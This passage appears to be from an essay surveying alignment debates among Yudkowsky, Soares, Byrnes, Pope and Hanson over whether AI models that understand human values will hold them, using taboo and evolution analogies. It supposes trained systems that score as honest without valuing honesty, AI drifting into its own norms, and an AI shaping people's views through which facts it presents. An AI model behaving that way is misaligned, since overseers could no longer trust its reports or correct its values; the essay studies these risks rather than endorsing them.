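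Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system can understand a value without having it, just as someone can predict what drunk people will say without drinking. Soares argued in 2022 that correct answers to moral questions are therefore little evidence of good aims. For example, an anthropologist who learned about a community's food taboo by asking questions may know every rule and still eat the forbidden animal without disgust. A child who grew up there and learned the taboo from people whose approval she needed might feel sick at the smell.

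Pretraining seems closer to the anthropologist's experience, since a model has to predict what swindlers write just as accurately as what honest people write. Reinforcement learning is a little more like the child's upbringing, but a system that values honesty could get the same scores as one that has only learned that honest answers score well. Understanding a norm therefore does not guarantee acting on it when circumstances change, though this does not show that a model trained in this way is unlikely to act on it. Byrnes considers the question open because he thinks no existing system has gone through the kind of change that would test it.

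Human evolution is weaker evidence here than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. Pope points out that modern people did not grow up in the ancestral environment and then move into the modern one. They learned what to want in the society they were born into, so their use of contraception does not show how a mind that has already finished learning behaves in a new situation. Other critics doubt that people have departed very far from what natural selection favors, since there are about 8 billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Byrnes answers that people's behavior would still surprise Ev, the imagined designer who carefully chose their drives. People who strongly wanted to spread their genes would pay to become sperm donors, and hardly anyone does. Ev could not foresee what people would want once they had invented so many new things to choose from.

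Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that the argument would also apply to human descendants, whose values will change unpredictably and who will be more powerful than people are now. He thinks that culture makes human desires very pliable, and suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares underestimate this because they think culture matters little compared with DNA. A commenter replied that random changes would ruin an engine but a good engineer's changes need not, and that values last when those who hold them deliberately pass them on. Hanson is right that the problem is not unique to AI. But if culture can change people's values so much, that is a reason to worry about future human values as well as a reason to worry less about machines.

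On the cultural view, values should also keep changing as knowledge accumulates. AI systems that built up knowledge without people would probably develop their own norms, even if they started with human ones. People could prevent this by taking part at every step and saying what they wanted as each new possibility appeared, roughly as they do with models today. Byrnes doubts that this would be enough once an AI understood a subject far better than people did. The AI would have to choose which facts and comparisons to give them, and its values would already affect that choice.
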